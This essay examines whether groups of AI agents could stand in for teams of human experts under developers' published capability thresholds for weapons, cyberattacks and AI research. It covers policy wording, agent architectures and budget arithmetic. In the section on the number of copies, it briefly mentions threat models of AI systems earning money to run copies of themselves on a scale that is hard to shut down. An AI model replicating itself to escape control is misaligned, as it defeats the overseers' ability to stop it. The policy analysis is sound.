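# Groups of AI agents as a substitute for teams of experts in AI risk thresholds

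## What capability thresholds and groups of AI agents are

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer says its model needs stronger safeguards. The companies that build the most advanced models publish these thresholds in their safety policies, mostly for help with biological and chemical weapons, for cyberattacks, and for the automation of AI research. Many thresholds describe what a model could do for a particular kind of user, such as a person with a science degree, a specialist, or a state laboratory. Several do not specify how many copies of the model may be at work. Yet anyone with enough computing power can run many copies at once and let them exchange messages. It is an open question whether such a group could do the work of a team of experts or only assist such a team.

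### What a threshold is for

Developers set capability thresholds in advance, test new models against them, and tighten their safeguards when a model reaches one. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found such thresholds in nine. The safeguards mainly protect the model from theft and stop users of the released model from getting dangerous help from it.

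OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, and the framework calls for halting development until OpenAI has specified safeguards good enough for that level. OpenAI first designated a model as Critical in September 2026, when *Path to Astra* assigned that level to its model Astra for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version of the framework is in preparation, so the levels may change. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a looser policy. For each threshold, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors, along with more ambitious measures that Anthropic recommends to the whole industry but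 does not promise to adopt alone.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. To meet both, OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over a model. Tests rarely settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, because they measure proxies for the real danger. OpenAI therefore combines test results with expert judgement, and has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.

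Capability thresholds refer to people because a model's danger depends on who is using it. The same model may help a beginner a great deal and a specialist hardly at all. The policies refer to three kinds of people. Novices have a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Experts have advanced training in the relevant field; Microsoft's policy, for example, refers to PhD-level education. The third kind is expert teams and state programmes, which have money, staff and laboratories. The thresholds that concern them form the expert-team tier. Higher tiers also need stronger safeguards, because a well-funded group can put far more work into stealing or tricking a model than a lone user can.

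### Uplift and substitution

For example, a team of ten engineers might design a footbridge. Six are general structural engineers, one specialises in soils and foundations, and one specialises in vibration, because people walking in step can make a light bridge sway. The ninth manages the project, and the tenth checks the calculations before construction starts.

Suppose that all ten stay on the team, start to use an AI model, and finish two months early or catch a mistake that they would have missed. This improvement is called uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the AI than without it. Measuring uplift requires a baseline for "without it", and developers choose different ones. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical threats compares the model with the tools of 2021, while Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons allows the comparison group to use the best AI models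 of 2023.

Now suppose that the vibration specialist resigns and the firm cannot find another. If the remaining nine and the model design a bridge as good as the ten would have, the model has substituted for her. Substitution means that the AI does a job that would otherwise require recruiting a person. This is not simply a large amount of uplift, because a model as good as the specialist adds little to a team that already has her but a great deal to a team that has lost her.

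The line between uplift and substitution is less clear for the six general engineers. If a model doubles their speed, three of them can do the work of six, so the uplift has in effect replaced the other three. Making the generalists faster doesn't replace the specialist, because no number of them will notice a problem that none of them knows exists.

Anthropic's policy has one threshold for models that "significantly help" people with basic training and another for models that "functionally substitute" for a scarce specialist while a human team does the rest. A further step would be to replace all ten engineers, so that the client gives a brief to a group of agents and gets back a finished, checked design. Anthropic has a threshold of roughly that scope for replacing its own research staff, but its threshold for novel weapons still assumes a human team.

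### Models, instances and agents

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets during training and that usually stay fixed afterwards. The model reads text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and writes one token at a time. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once. Instructions, documents, earlier messages and the model's own output must all fit within it.

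An instance is one running copy of a model. An agent is an instance with tools and a goal that acts over many steps. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines it more briefly as a language model that uses tools in a loop. In each turn of the loop, the model writes a request, for example to search the web or run code. Ordinary software, called the harness or scaffolding, carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. The harness also gives the model its tools, a memory that outlasts the context window, and channels to other agents. The same model weights can do more with a better harness, which is one reason OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

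Copies of one model have the same weights, so they all learned the same things in training. A copy doesn't know what another has read since then unless somebody passes it on. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents differ only in their context, their scaffolding and the underlying model, so copies of one model with the same scaffolding differ only in context. The scaffolding usually picks each token with some randomness, which also makes copies behave differently, but its lasting effect is to make their contexts drift apart. An instruction such as "you are the vibration specialist" is also part of the context. It may steer a copy towards other parts of what it knows, but it adds no training that the other copies lack. Human engineers differ far more deeply because they have studied different things and made different mistakes.

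### Two ways to organise a group

In the simpler arrangement, an agent called the orchestrator splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents, called subagents, and combines their results. Anthropic's research feature works this way. One of the company's examples is a request for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms.

The orchestrator first makes a plan and saves it to memory outside the context window. In the 2025 version, the plan could otherwise have been lost because the harness cut off any text beyond 200,000 tokens. The orchestrator then divides the job, perhaps by company, and writes an instruction for each subagent. A good instruction contains an objective, an answer format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task. Anthropic arrived at this list after trying shorter instructions. When the orchestrator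 asked only for research on the semiconductor shortage, one subagent researched the 2021 car chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains.

Each subagent then works in its own context window, where it searches, judges the results, searches again and reports back. The orchestrator receives the report but not the pages the subagent read, which saves space in its own window. In an example from Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, one agent reads a full order history and passes on 50 to 100 tokens. The orchestrator then merges the reports, looks for gaps, and either starts more subagents or ends the search. Before the user sees the text, a final agent matches its claims to their sources.

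Summaries lose information, so Anthropic suggests that subagents save long results as files and send back only a reference. More seriously, the orchestrator in the 2025 system waited for a whole batch of subagents to finish and could not redirect them while they worked, and the subagents could not coordinate with each other.

The other arrangement is a group of peers, in which agents run side by side for a long time and none has to be in charge. For one set of experiments, Anthropic gave each agent its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), along with a forum that all the agents could read and write to and a shared repository (a store of files that tracks every change). The basic instruction was to form teams and work together. An agent can read the forum, announce what it will work on, do the work and submit its changes to the repository. Other agents may then build on those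 changes or find that they conflict with their own.

Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for a feature of its programming tool, describes a more regulated version. The agents share a list of tasks marked pending, in progress or completed. Agents can't claim a task that depends on an unfinished one. An agent with nothing to do claims the next open task, and a file lock prevents two agents from claiming the same one. Each agent also has a mailbox for messages from the others. A lead agent still creates the tasks and combines the findings, so this is a hybrid. Pure forms are probably rare. In some runs of the forum experiment, Anthropic also named one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

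The two forms differ in how much an agent has to know about the others. An orchestrator can use a subagent much as it uses a search engine, by sending a defined request and getting back a defined answer. A peer has to keep track of what the other agents are doing and sometimes contradict them, which takes a lot of reading. If every agent writes one 500-token report, an orchestrator with nine subagents reads 4,500 tokens. If ten peers all read each other's reports on a forum, each of them reads 4,500 tokens and the group reads 45,000. A group of a hundred peers would read nearly five million tokens in a single round. In practice, agents can skip posts, but they may miss an important one.

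### Headcount and coordination

The footbridge firm benefits in two ways from having ten people. The first comes from headcount. Ten people working forty-hour weeks supply 400 hours of work a week, and together they have a combination of skills in soils, vibration and project management that none of them has alone.

The second comes from coordination, without which eight capable engineers would design good parts of a bridge that do not fit together. Somebody has to divide the work, so that one engineer designs the deck and another the piers. Somebody also has to integrate it. If the deck gets heavier, for example, the foundations must grow, and their drawings must be updated. The reviewer checks calculations that she did not make herself. The team also has to make some decisions once and stick to them, such as whether to use steel or timber, or whether a doubtful soil sample justifies a delay.

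Running more instances of a model adds working hours almost immediately, for the price of the tokens. It is less clear whether the instances also add different skills, since they all run on the same weights. Adding instances does not add coordination, which may come from an orchestrator's instructions, rules built into a harness, discussion among the agents, or a person who divides the work and combines the results. If that person also makes the decisions, the agents have replaced the team's individual workers but not the team as a whole.

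Coordination cost is the time and tokens that a group uses to divide work, exchange messages, wait and merge results. It varies widely with the task. Inspecting photographs of a thousand bridges for cracks needs almost no coordination, because no photograph depends on another. Designing a bridge needs a great deal. It is also a long-horizon task, meaning one that takes hours or more and whose later steps depend on earlier ones. If someone misreads a soil survey in the first week, a colleague who never saw the survey can design the wrong foundation in the tenth.

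Ten agents usually use more tokens than one, so a group may do better simply because it uses more. Researchers control for this with matched compute, a comparison in which the single agent and the group are allowed the same total number of tokens or amount of computation. This standard is demanding for the group, which has to use part of its budget on coordination. It is also not always the right standard, because a buyer who needs the bridge design by Friday may be willing to pay ten times as much for it.

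Human teams are an imperfect guide to how agents should divide their work. Anthropic points out that human organisations may spend a lot of time in meetings agreeing on a direction before they build anything, and that their members specialise over time. For an agent, handing over context takes about as many resources as acting on it, and an operator can duplicate an agent or give it a different job at any moment. A firm that could copy and dismiss its specialists this easily would be unlikely to keep its current structure.

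## The view that AI matters as a helper to human experts

On one view of AI risk, a model is dangerous mainly because it helps people who already want to do harm. These people form the plan, find the money, rent the premises and handle the materials, and the model provides knowledge or speed they lack. Developers who take this view base their thresholds on how much uplift a model gives a certain kind of person or team. Most published thresholds for biological and chemical weapons follow this pattern, but those for cyberattacks and AI research often do not. Anthropic's policy contains both kinds.

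### From a state programme to one missing specialist

Anthropic introduced its expert-team threshold for weapons in March 2025 and called it CBRN-4, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model crossed the threshold if it could substantially improve what a moderately resourced state programme with its own expert teams could develop. The model might do this by designing new weapons, greatly speeding up existing work, or removing technical barriers. An appendix gave a more concrete standard, under which the model would have to enable people with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to come close to matching a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

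That is a lot to expect of a helper. In the footbridge example, ten recent graduates using a model would have to produce a design nearly as good as the best bridge firm's. They would still do the work, but most of the expertise would come from the model.

Anthropic removed the reference to states from the threshold in February 2026. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model crossed the threshold if it significantly helped threat actors, such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", to make or obtain weapons and use them. The potential damage had to far exceed that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The new threshold covered only chemical and biological weapons, and it no longer compared a junior team with a world-class one.

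To cross the threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model must be able to "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. Anthropic introduced this wording in version 3.3, of 26 May 2026, and kept it in version 3.4, of 8 July. It gives the example of a hypothetical team that has plenty of resources but would normally have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. If the team can use the model to get from design to deployment without that recruit, the model has crossed the threshold.

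The footnotes define the terms. Anthropic's example of such a team is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top international programmes. It says it means the sort of team that a real threat actor could assemble. It suggests "hundreds" for the number of specialists. The weapons are those that could cause events at least as bad as COVID-19.

These changes made the threshold stricter about the kind of help a model must give, but looser about the scale of harm. In 2025, a model could meet the threshold by speeding up a state programme's existing work. Under the current wording, a model that halves a team's development time but doesn't replace the specialist it lacks would probably not count. But a weapon as destructive as COVID-19 now qualifies, while version 3.0 required a far more destructive one. The threshold also now applies to a much smaller organisation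 than a state programme, and the model has to fill one post instead of raising a whole team to world-class level.

In its public list of versions, Anthropic (2026) described the May revision as a way to more closely track the threat it is concerned about. Part of the reason is probably that "significantly help" is vague. A model that reads papers and writes code well helps almost any scientific team, even if it knows nothing the team doesn't. The "functionally substitute" wording ties the threshold to a specific gap in a specific team.

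Crossing the threshold now has fewer automatic consequences. Under version 2.2, Anthropic expected a model at this level to need a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-4 (AI Safety Level 4), which it had not yet specified. Under version 3.4, it plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 safeguards to a wider range of uses, and it recommends stricter measures for the whole industry.

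### Replacing a whole research staff

Version 3.4 also has a threshold for AI systems that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of "large, top-tier teams of human researchers". It applies to fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic gives energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as examples. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research, partly because current systems are probably strongest there and partly because progress there could quickly bring on all the other dangers.

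Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had two thresholds for AI research. A model crossed the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. The higher one was two years of progress in a single year. To define this, Anthropic estimated that "effective" training compute, which counts better methods as well as more computation, grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. It reached this figure by multiplying 4.2 for extra computation, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements made after the main training. Two years of such growth would be 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold. Version 3.0 dropped the lower threshold and kept only the higher one.

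Version 3.4 again defines the threshold partly by the jobs a model could do, but on a larger scale. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers "at competitive costs", which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. A model also crosses it if the pace of AI progress doubles, provided that automated research plausibly contributed a lot to the doubling and further acceleration seems likely to result.

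The cost clause keeps the threshold practical, since a system that could do the staff's work only at a thousand times the price would change little. It also puts a loose limit on the number of copies. If a company spends $500 million a year on 500 researchers, the AI system that replaces them may cost up to $2.5 billion a year. At $1 million per agent per year, that pays for 2,500 agents, or five for each researcher. At $50,000, it pays for 50,000 agents, or a hundred for each. Anthropic doesn't specify a number or say how the agents would organise themselves, but a single copy in a single conversation could hardly replace an entire research staff, so the threshold must allow for a group. The threshold may still leave some people in place, because it covers scientists and engineers but not the managers and executives who set goals and allocate computing power.

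The second way of crossing the threshold depends on the speed of progress, not on who does the work. Doubling the pace means squaring the yearly multiplier, so a year that would have brought a 9-fold improvement brings an 81-fold one. Doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the pace of progress. Anthropic clarified this in April 2026 after readers found the wording of version 3.0 ambiguous. In July it specified that the threshold has not been crossed if progress stays steady only because AI makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, however large the AI's contribution.

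The claim that capability thresholds treat AI as a single assistant is only partly true. Within sixteen months, Anthropic's expert-team threshold for weapons changed from AI that raises a whole team's capabilities to AI that fills one post. Over the same period, its AI research thresholds, which are based on job descriptions, changed from AI that can do the work of one junior employee to AI that can do the work of the entire research staff.

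### How other developers divide the work

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in a passage quoted by METR, generally defines thresholds by what an AI system could help someone do or could do on its own. The table below shows how OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft divide the work between people and the model. The weapons rows use the wordings METR had collected by December 2025, and the cybersecurity row is based on OpenAI's September 2026 announcement about Astra.

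| Threshold | People involved | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Novices with a basic technical background | Gives meaningful help in creating known threats |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | An expert | Enables the expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical (alternative) | None | Completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle, using connected equipment |
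| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Nobody who guides each step | Finds unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develops ways to exploit them |
| Google DeepMind, weapons uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Adds to the expected harm, on a severe scale |
| Meta, known high-impact biological weapons | A well-resourced group of highly skilled people | Lets the group obtain an agent and scale up production |
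| Meta, new high-impact biological weapons | A group with extensive resources | Meaningfully speeds up development |
| Microsoft, weapons, Critical | An expert or a low-skilled person | Helps the expert with a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known one much easier for the low-skilled person |

Meta follows the helper view most consistently. It defines its high and moderate risk levels by how much uplift a model gives towards a threat scenario, and each of its chemical and biological scenarios involves a group of people. The least skilled of these groups are "small cells" that, with the model, can reliably carry out complex laboratory procedures. Amazon and Magic, a company that builds coding models, likewise describe the danger as guidance that a model gives to a malicious person.

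The thresholds leave people out mainly where the work is done on computers, as in cybersecurity and AI research. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), one way a model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity is by planning and carrying out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework had a threshold for automating the work of a team of researchers, similar to Anthropic's threshold for automating the work of its own staff.

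The pattern has exceptions in both directions. OpenAI's alternative route to Critical for biological and chemical threats involves no people, although the work is physical. It depends on equipment that a model can operate. OpenAI may have included this route because of how it distinguishes High capability from Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capability as something that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as something that could open up unprecedented ones. Making a weapon without anyone who has laboratory skills would be an unprecedented route.

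The other exception is OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement, which the 2025 framework compared to giving every researcher an assistant. Although this threshold covers work done on computers, it describes AI that helps researchers rather than replacing them. It also implies many copies of the AI, at least one for each researcher. But each copy works for a different person, and the researchers still coordinate the work, so even hundreds of these assistants would not amount to a team.

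OpenAI is rewriting the framework, which may change these wordings. In August 2026, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that much of the document dates from 2023. OpenAI notes that this was well before any model came close to today's capabilities in these fields.

### The case for keeping people in the thresholds

The helper view starts from the fact that the likely attackers are people and that building a weapon takes more than knowledge. Anthropic lists stages from design through testing and formulation to dissemination. A model can do much of the design, but the later stages need materials, equipment and people who can handle them. If a team has one laboratory, a hundred copies of a model may give it more designs without increasing the number it can test. A threshold that ignored the team would therefore leave out its capacity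 for physical work, which limits the project.

This argument is strongest while people must do the laboratory work. METR mentions that a model might one day make a biological threat through a cloud laboratory, which carries out experiments ordered over the internet. If that became practical, an attacker would need fewer staff and perhaps no premises, and OpenAI's alternative route to Critical would describe the danger better than a threshold based on a team. The argument is also weak for cyberattacks, which need hardly any physical work.

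The other main reason to keep people in the analysis is that expertise is scarce. A weapons programme with millions of dollars can buy equipment and hire good graduates, but it can't easily hire one of a few hundred leading specialists, because most would presumably refuse and some might report the offer. A model that replaces the specialist may therefore make the project possible, whereas one that replaces a graduate only saves a salary. On this reasoning, Anthropic is right to ignore most of the work that a model could do for a weapons team and concentrate on the expertise that the team can't get elsewhere. Running more copies of a model doesn't change this if none of them has the specialist's knowledge.

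This reasoning assumes that expertise is the only thing in short supply. Anthropic treats it as the primary barrier "currently", and that may be true of a wealthy programme with plenty of graduates. A smaller group might have enough knowledge but too few trustworthy people to do all the work in secret.

Supporters of the helper view can also argue that a model's help to people is easier to measure than its ability to replace a whole research staff. Researchers can give the same task to two similar groups, let one use the model, and compare the results. For its novice threshold, Anthropic's version 2.2 compared full access to the model with the online resources of 2023, and assumed attackers who had funding and up to a year but no specialist training at the start. METR reports that Anthropic ran uplift trials of this kind with novices for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Anthropic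 revised its threshold for replacing a research staff twice between April and July 2026, and concedes in the latest version that it has "proven difficult to operationalize".

But this advantage is largest for novices, who are easy to recruit for a study. Even for novices, Anthropic admitted in a footnote to version 2.2 that the comparison is hard to make in practice. Uplift could in principle be measured at the expert-team tier, but a proper trial would need several well-funded teams, some with a world-leading specialist and some with the model in the specialist's place. Only a few hundred such specialists exist, so nobody is likely to run it. The 2023 baseline also gets harder to recreate each year, as fewer scientists work without newer models.

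Finally, a developer can use a threshold that specifies the attacker to decide whom to defend against. For the novice threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers protect their models from individuals and fairly small teams, and from opportunistic theft. For the specialist threshold, it recommends protection that would withstand well-resourced and well-staffed attackers, which probably means about the fourth of the five security levels that RAND, an American research organisation, has defined for protecting model weights. However, a developer can choose its defences without including a human team in the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for automated research doesn't include one, but its recommendations for that threshold still cover attackers backed by leading states, as well as the company's own employees up to the chief executive.

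### The number of copies

Critics of the helper view can object that these wordings leave out how many agents a team may use and for how long, which affects whether a model meets the threshold. Anthropic's specialist threshold applies to what a team could do "using the model", which might mean one chat window or a thousand agents working for a month. The budget in the footnote is enough for many agents. If a team spent $1 million on the model and one agent cost $100 a day, it could run 27 agents every day for a year. Two evaluators could therefore test the same model against the same threshold, one with a single assistant and the other with a large group of agents, and reach opposite conclusions.

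Anthropic's policy does not directly address this. Version 2.2 had a checkpoint for autonomous work, partly as an early warning of systems that might earn money and use it to run copies of themselves on a scale that is hard to shut down. OpenAI lists autonomous replication among the areas for which it is still developing threat models and tests. Both companies are concerned here with an AI system escaping control, which is a separate problem from a person paying for a hundred copies and keeping control of them.

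The threshold wordings could still be read as including groups of agents. "Using the model" sets no upper limit, so the natural limit is what the team can afford. When Anthropic revised its policy in 2024, it required its testers to match the effort expected of potential adversaries, which would mean running many copies if adversaries would. OpenAI applies its thresholds to "covered systems", and Google DeepMind to "models or systems", and a group of agents with a shared harness can reasonably count as one system. This reading is fair, but the wordings don't require evaluators to test a group, so a developer that tests only a single assistant can still claim to have followed them.

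Anthropic could also point to its threshold for automated research, which lists weapons development as one of its fields. A group of agents that did the work of a large weapons research team would cross that threshold whether or not it crossed the specialist one. But Anthropic currently assesses only AI research under the automated research threshold. The threshold also refers to large, top-tier teams, so a group of agents that replaced ten ordinary scientists would fall well short of it.

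Another reply is that a model would cross the specialist threshold first, so the developer would already have had a warning. A group of agents that can replace a whole team can presumably replace the team's specialist too. The reply fails if agents can do the team's ordinary jobs before they can do the specialist's.

Suppose that the vibration specialist leaves the footbridge firm and takes on a bridge alone, with agents in place of her nine former colleagues. The agents supply the ordinary engineering that she would otherwise have hired people to do, but not the scarce expertise, which she already has. A weapons specialist who worked this way would be hard to fit into Anthropic's current threshold, which describes a team that lacks a specialist. The broader February 2026 wording, "significantly help", would probably have covered the case. OpenAI's Critical level still covers it, since it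 applies to a model that enables a single expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

For weapons, this gap is probably narrow now. Few people have the expertise, fewer would misuse it, and a lone specialist would still need help in the laboratory. The gap would widen if laboratories became automated, or if agents became good enough at ordinary scientific work that a specialist no longer needed colleagues for desk work.

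## The view that copies of one model can staff the whole team

Some writers expect AI to replace a specialist's colleagues and then the specialist. They argue that once a model can do a job, anyone can run as many copies of the model as they can pay for, so they can buy a whole team instead of recruiting one.

The best-known version of this view comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei’s Vision* quotes, he wrote that the computers used to train what he calls powerful AI could then run millions of instances of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The instances could take on unrelated tasks or "all work together in the same way humans would collaborate". He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

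In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei compares powerful AI to a country of 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. Fortune (2026) reported that he expects computing clusters to be large enough to run millions of instances by about 2027. One way to reach the equivalent of 50 million people, though not necessarily his, is to run five million copies at ten times human speed. Amodei thinks powerful AI could be one to two years away but could also take considerably longer.

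### The argument from copying

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, makes the case in more detail in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). He describes companies in which AI does every job from engineer to chief executive. He thinks most people ask how clever a single model will be and overlook the "collective advantages" of digital workers.

Patel first argues that skill is easier to copy in AIs than in people. A firm that wants a second engineer as good as its best one has to find, persuade and train another person, and may fail. If its best engineer is an AI, it only has to pay for the computation to run another copy. Patel imagines Google with a million AI engineers who have the skill, judgement and unwritten know-how of its most celebrated human ones. Because the cost of training is spread across all the copies, a developer could also afford to train them more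 deeply than any person, giving them the equivalent of a PhD in every relevant field.

Copies also need no recruiting, induction or sleep. A person who works 2,000 hours a year covers less than a quarter of the year's 8,760 hours, while an agent can run for all of them. A project could use a hundred agents on Monday and three on Thursday.

Copies can also pool what they learn by writing notes that all the others can read. Patel goes much further and imagines a central AI executive that sends out specialised copies of itself and later absorbs what they have learned. The copies would exchange the model's internal numerical representations instead of sentences, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". Today's agents mostly share what they learn only through text, which each of them has to read.

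A model that can fill a role once can fill it many times. Patel says a firm could also copy a small team that works well together and set the copies to work on a thousand projects. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't personally oversee 200,000 employees, but Patel says copies of an AI version of him could replace all 30,000 middle managers and follow a single plan. Patel thinks this would end the principal-agent problem inside the firm, in which employees pursue aims other than their employer's.

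Patel is only 25% sure that automated firms will work roughly like this, and he assumes AI that can do basically anything a person can. He also expects the workers to be specialised versions of the central model rather than identical copies. He thinks the principal-agent problem between the firm and its shareholders would get worse, since the shareholders would know as little as they do now while the AI workers would know everything. A client who ordered a footbridge from a group of agents would be in a similar position to the shareholders.

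### How many copies the chips could run

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), of the research institute Epoch AI, estimate this figure by dividing the number of tokens OpenAI's models generate in a day by the number equivalent to a day of human work.

OpenAI's chips for running models were equivalent to about 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and could perform about 10²⁵ operations a day. If GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, that allows 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. An estimate based on ChatGPT's message traffic was about 20 trillion, and the combined median was 19 trillion.

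The number of tokens equivalent to a day of human work is harder to estimate. People think at about 380 words a minute, or some 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million workers. But a token from GPT-5 may be worth less than a token of human thought. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Denain and colleagues combined the two methods and estimated 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain gives only about 100,000.

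The range is so wide that the estimate shows little more than that the number is large. The estimate also covers only tasks that AI can already do, so seven million digital workers could not take over seven million jobs. The number has probably grown since, because OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. But customers compete for the same chips, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

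AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that at the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. Multiplying the number of copies by their speed gives the equivalent of 50 million workers, the same as the population of Amodei's "country of geniuses".

Totals like these matter for the world economy and the pace of AI research, but much less for a weapons programme or an engineering firm. Either would need so few of the chips that it would run out of money before it ran short of them.

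### What a budget buys

Suppose, for illustration, that a group has $2 million to spend on agents that cost $10 an hour. The money buys 200,000 agent-hours, or 100 person-years of 2,000 hours each. If only half of the output is usable, 50 person-years remain. If every 20 agent-hours also need one hour of human review, the group needs 10,000 hours of review, which is a year's work for five people whose pay is not part of the $2 million.

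The real price of running an agent is uncertain. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 research project in which nine of Anthropic's agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computation. That is $22.50 per agent-hour, which may include the cost of their experiments. At this price, an agent that runs all year costs about $197,000. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, the cost limit in Anthropic's research threshold would then allow about 25 agents per researcher.

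Denain and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour of a software engineer's work for $1 to $10, while the engineer would earn $50 to $100. Prices also differ greatly between models. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI claimed in November 2026 that its new Astra model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at about 5% of the estimated cost per task.

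The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the budget at $2 million.

| Assumption | Usable person-years | Reviewers needed for a year | Usable person-years per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| $22.50 per agent-hour | 22 | 2.2 | 10 |
| $1 per agent-hour | 500 | 50 | 10 |
| A quarter of the output is usable | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| One hour of review for every two agent-hours | 50 | 50 | 1 |

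The price strongly affects how much work the group gets, but not how much it gets per reviewer, which depends only on the usable share and the amount of review (0.5 × 20 = 10). The amount of review is therefore the assumption that matters most to whether agents can replace a team. In the last row, the group employs one person for every person-year of usable work, so the agents have not replaced anybody.

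The reviewers also have to understand what they are checking. If only a vibration specialist can tell whether the agents' vibration analysis is sound, the footbridge firm still has to find one, even if it needs her for just one hour in twenty.

One hour in twenty is probably optimistic for non-routine work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Even so, Epoch AI would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it, and somebody had to find and fix each mistake.

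The exception was making basic charts, a task that Epoch AI had dropped from the test. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, so the institute now partly automates that step. Review can evidently fall a lot for a particular task, so a single ratio for a whole team doesn't show the large differences between its members' jobs.

### Agents in use at Anthropic

Anthropic already runs agents on a much larger scale than these sums assume. In September 2026 it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a set of figures meant to give the public a clearer view of its AI research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research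 and development* gives the number as over 30,000.

Running around the clock, 30,000 agents work as many hours in a year as 131,000 people who each work 2,000 hours. If each agent counted as a worker, this would be a much larger staff than that of the leading AI laboratories, whose combined workforce Denain and colleagues put at about 10,000 in 2025.

But the count is a poor measure of how much work the agents do. It treats an agent that spends a week on an experiment the same as one that looks up a file for another agent, and it includes agents whose work somebody later throws away. It also doesn't show who decides what to do. Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that this means Claude can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area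 of this work in which Claude operates fully autonomously.

The agents' output grows faster than its value. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before they had coding agents. Anthropic said this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was a fourfold gain, and the company believed the true gain was somewhat lower.

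The effect on overall progress seems smaller still. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a METR investigation of Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and Anthropic told METR that the gain came mainly from AI assisting people rather than working autonomously. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

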